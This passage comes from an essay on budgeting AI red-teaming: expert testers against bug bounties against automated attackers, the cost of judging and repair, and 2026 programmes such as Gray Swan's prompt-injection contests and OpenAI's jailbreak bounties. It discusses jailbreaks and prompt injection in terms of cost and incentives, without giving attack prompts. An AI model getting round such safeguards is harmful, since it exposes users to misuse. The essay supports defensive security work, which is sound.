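4. The developer can reuse what the experts find. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for its image generator DALL-E 3. It took prompts from human testers, had GPT-4 generate more like them and used the result as an automated test. The cost of a find can then be spread over many releases.

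The third premise is the weakest. A bigger automated search might have found the same jailbreaks, and AI is making some kinds of expertise much cheaper, as the falling cost of finding a flaw in Chrome's code showed. But a developer about to release a model can't wait for prices to fall, because attackers will start searching as soon as it is released. This is therefore a stronger objection to keeping a permanent team of experts than to hiring them for a few weeks before a release.

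Experts may also become harder to hire. Attacking an AI agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, according to Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming contests (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). He also said that the best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and that an undergraduate could become fairly competent without years of experience. If he is right, a developer could recruit by results instead of credentials and train some of the people it needs.

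### The case for a bounty

The premises here are mostly about incentives.

1. Different people find different flaws, so new searchers add more than extra hours from the same ones.
2. The developer pays only for results, and the searchers bear the cost of failure.
3. The rules reward new flaws, not more examples of old ones.
4. Checking the reports costs less than the valid ones are worth.

Whether the last two hold depends on the contest's rules. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and other players could take the prize by finding a shorter one. Shortening an attack that already works rarely exposes a new flaw. A prize for the first person to break a target would suit a developer's needs better.

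The fourth premise is the weakest, as Hale's account of the flood of AI-generated reports at GitHub shows. One remedy is to ask for stronger evidence. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety flaws in March and accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. This rule removes most lucky successes and saves staff from testing unreliable reports. But it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, even though an attacker who tried it 22 times would have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

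A large reward may also buy less searching than it seems to. A hunter with a 10 per cent chance of winning $50,000 earns $5,000 on average, which pays for 36 hours at $139 an hour. A company that wants people to spend hundreds of hours on a strong model may have to pay some of them by the hour.

### The case for computing

A developer that spends its money on automated attacks is relying on these premises.

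1. More attempts keep finding new flaws, even though the returns fall.
2. Making and judging each attempt costs little.
3. The developer can run the same search again on every new version of the model.
4. The flaws that the program can't find are not much more harmful than those it can.

Red-teaming can harm the people who do it, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, because they have to think like attackers and read harmful material. Automation can at least reduce how much of that material people see, which is also an advantage, though a count of flaws doesn't include it.

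The main objection is to the fourth premise. A program's discovery curve describes only the attacks the program can generate, so the curve can flatten while serious flaws remain.

Making more attempts can also leave people with more to read. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes a trial in which seven biology experts tested two models, once with an automated tool and once by hand. With the tool, they produced hundreds of conversations. By hand, the median was five per session, although some conversations ran to 50 messages. The tool's conversations generally scored as more dangerous, but only the increase in the models' willingness to help was consistent across both models. Some increase is likely because the highest of several hundred scores will usually beat the highest of five. The experts still preferred to work by hand when an attack needed creativity or close knowledge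 of the subject. Clarke's company, Faculty, built the tool, and seven people is a small sample, but his conclusion that analysis becomes the bottleneck is plausible, because experts still have to decide which replies matter.

### How the goal changes the split

The examples so far assume the developer wants to find and fix as many harmful flaws as possible. Other goals call for different splits of the budget.

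To measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, the developer needs a random sample of realistic requests and a reliable judge. Red-teamers are the wrong people to write these requests because they look for unusual ones. At 10 cents each, 3,000 requests would cost $300, but having a person check every reply at $10 each would cost another $30,000. The developer could save much of that by having people check only the doubtful replies and a random sample of the rest.

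When the goal is to find any universal jailbreak, only the first find counts. Suppose each $1,000 spent on experts has a 1 per cent chance of finding one, and each $1,000 spent on automation has a 0.1 per cent chance. Spending $100,000 on experts then gives a 63 per cent chance of success, compared with about 10 per cent for automation. Moving any money from experts to automation lowers the chance, so the developer should spend the whole budget on experts.

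That changes if the developer doesn't know which method can succeed. Suppose only one of the two methods can find the jailbreak, each is equally likely to be the method that works, and that method has a 3 per cent chance of finding it for every $1,000 spent. Spending the whole budget on one method gives a 48 per cent chance of success, while splitting it equally gives 78 per cent.

A developer that wants training data needs many successful attacks, and slight variations are useful because the model has to learn to resist all of them. The price per success is therefore more relevant here than in the search for flaws, where it is a poor guide. This favours contests and especially automated attackers such as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI trained GPT-Red because existing red-teaming could not keep up with its models. But ten thousand versions of one attack won't teach a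 model to resist a different one, so some of the money should go to whoever finds new kinds of attack.

### Judging and repair

A developer needs to budget for judging the results of attacks as well as for running them. In *AutoRISE*, judging took 54 to 72 per cent of the spending, because three AI judges scored every attempt. If judging takes 60 per cent, halving the cost of everything else lowers the total by only 20 per cent.

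Human judges cost far more than AI judges. *PentestJudge* (2025) compared people with AI models at grading records of AI agents that were trying to break into computer systems. At $120 an hour, a person cost about $94 per record. One of the cheap models cost 82 cents per record, but it scored only 0.74 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed successes and false alarms. The models tested are now more than a year old, so newer ones have probably narrowed the gap in accuracy.

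A common compromise is to have a program judge every attempt and a person check the apparent successes. The judge in the first section's example wrongly marks 5 per cent of failures as successes, so 10,000 attempts at a true success rate of 2 per cent would produce about 680 apparent successes. If a person spends five minutes on each at $120 an hour, checking them costs $6,800, while the attempts themselves cost $1,000 at 10 cents each. Grouping similar attacks before checking them would reduce the cost, but careless grouping could hide a second flaw.

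At a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, participants had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad reply, so they did some of the checking themselves. A team of judges still worked the whole weekend to assess every report (CSET, 2024). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that automation can repeat a test many times but can't decide what should count as a failure.

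The larger contest used AI judges first and let human experts from the UK AI Security Institute settle appeals. This is cheaper than having people read everything, but it probably corrects only the cases where the AI judge rejected a real success, because players have no good reason to appeal when it accepts a false one.

Repairs come out of the same budget. In the $100,000 example, suppose the developer must also spend $2,000 to check and fix each flaw, whichever method found it. It should still spend $43,000 on automation, but repairs take $37,000, which leaves only about $20,000 for expert time. The total falls from 22 flaws to about 18. Expert time loses most of its funding because the flaws experts find are the most expensive to find, and it would keep more if those flaws were also the most harmful.

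Finding more flaws than engineers can fix before a release may still be useful, because it can persuade the developer to delay. But if the release date is fixed, the money would be better spent on repairs.

### When to search, and with whom

A flaw that the developer fixes before release does no harm to users. If the developer fixes it three months into a model's six months of use, attackers have already had half of their opportunities to exploit it. This favours early spending, but an early version of a model may differ from the final one. Ahmad and colleagues note that tests on early versions can shape later training, but the results may be out of date by release. Only the released product has every safeguard in place, including account bans, and by then users are already exposed. A developer can divide its budget between testing before and after release, spending the most on a nearly finished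 version that it still has time to change.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system the company had not yet released. The program began with people who had taken part in Anthropic's previous bounty. Returning testers need less time to learn the rules, but they may already have used their best ideas in the last round.

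New testers help most when they search differently from the old ones, as the 25-flaw example showed. But they need time to learn the system. A newcomer who spends 10 of 40 paid hours learning it is the better hire only if they find more in the remaining 30 than a veteran would in 40. A developer could keep a few experienced testers and replace the rest for each release, then compare what the two groups find.

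OpenAI does something like this in its bounty for biological misuse. It accepts applications continuously and doesn't make past applicants reapply. On 27 July 2026, it stopped accepting jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and counted only those of the newer GPT-5.6. Switching models on a fixed date keeps people from spending effort on one the company is about to replace.

### What developers and public institutes do in 2026

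Most red-teaming budgets cover a combination of methods. Gray Swan relaunched its public platform in October 2026 with a prompt injection contest that offered $300,000 in prizes. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, and that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. The company also runs private contests for AI developers, in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes test models without their usual safeguards.

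Gray Swan's public platform now has exercises for beginners, and the best performers can be invited to work on commercial tests. This lets the company find skilled people by watching what they do. About 15,000 people belong to its online community, and Fredrikson says the number would be falling if the company hadn't worked to keep them interested.

Public institutes contribute through the same contests. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from Reflection, Gray Swan built its recurring prompt injection contest with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. The contest had six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, more often than the quarterly rounds Dziemian and colleagues had planned. Regular rounds with new scenarios cost more than one large contest, but they let developers test new models and bring in new people.

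OpenAI uses different methods for different flaws. It trained GPT-Red for prompt injection. Pogorelec reports that its engineers also use the company's models to find and reproduce software vulnerabilities and to test fixes. OpenAI's public bounty for safety flaws covers prompt injection and other harmful actions by agents but excludes general jailbreaks. For those, the company runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological misuse.

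The rewards give a rough idea of what OpenAI values. Quinn reports that the safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for flaws in OpenAI's agents. In the biological bounty, OpenAI doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. These amounts reflect search time as well as harm, because a company has to pay more for flaws that take longer to find. The increase could mean that OpenAI now considers such a jailbreak more dangerous, or that too few people were willing to look for one for $25,000.
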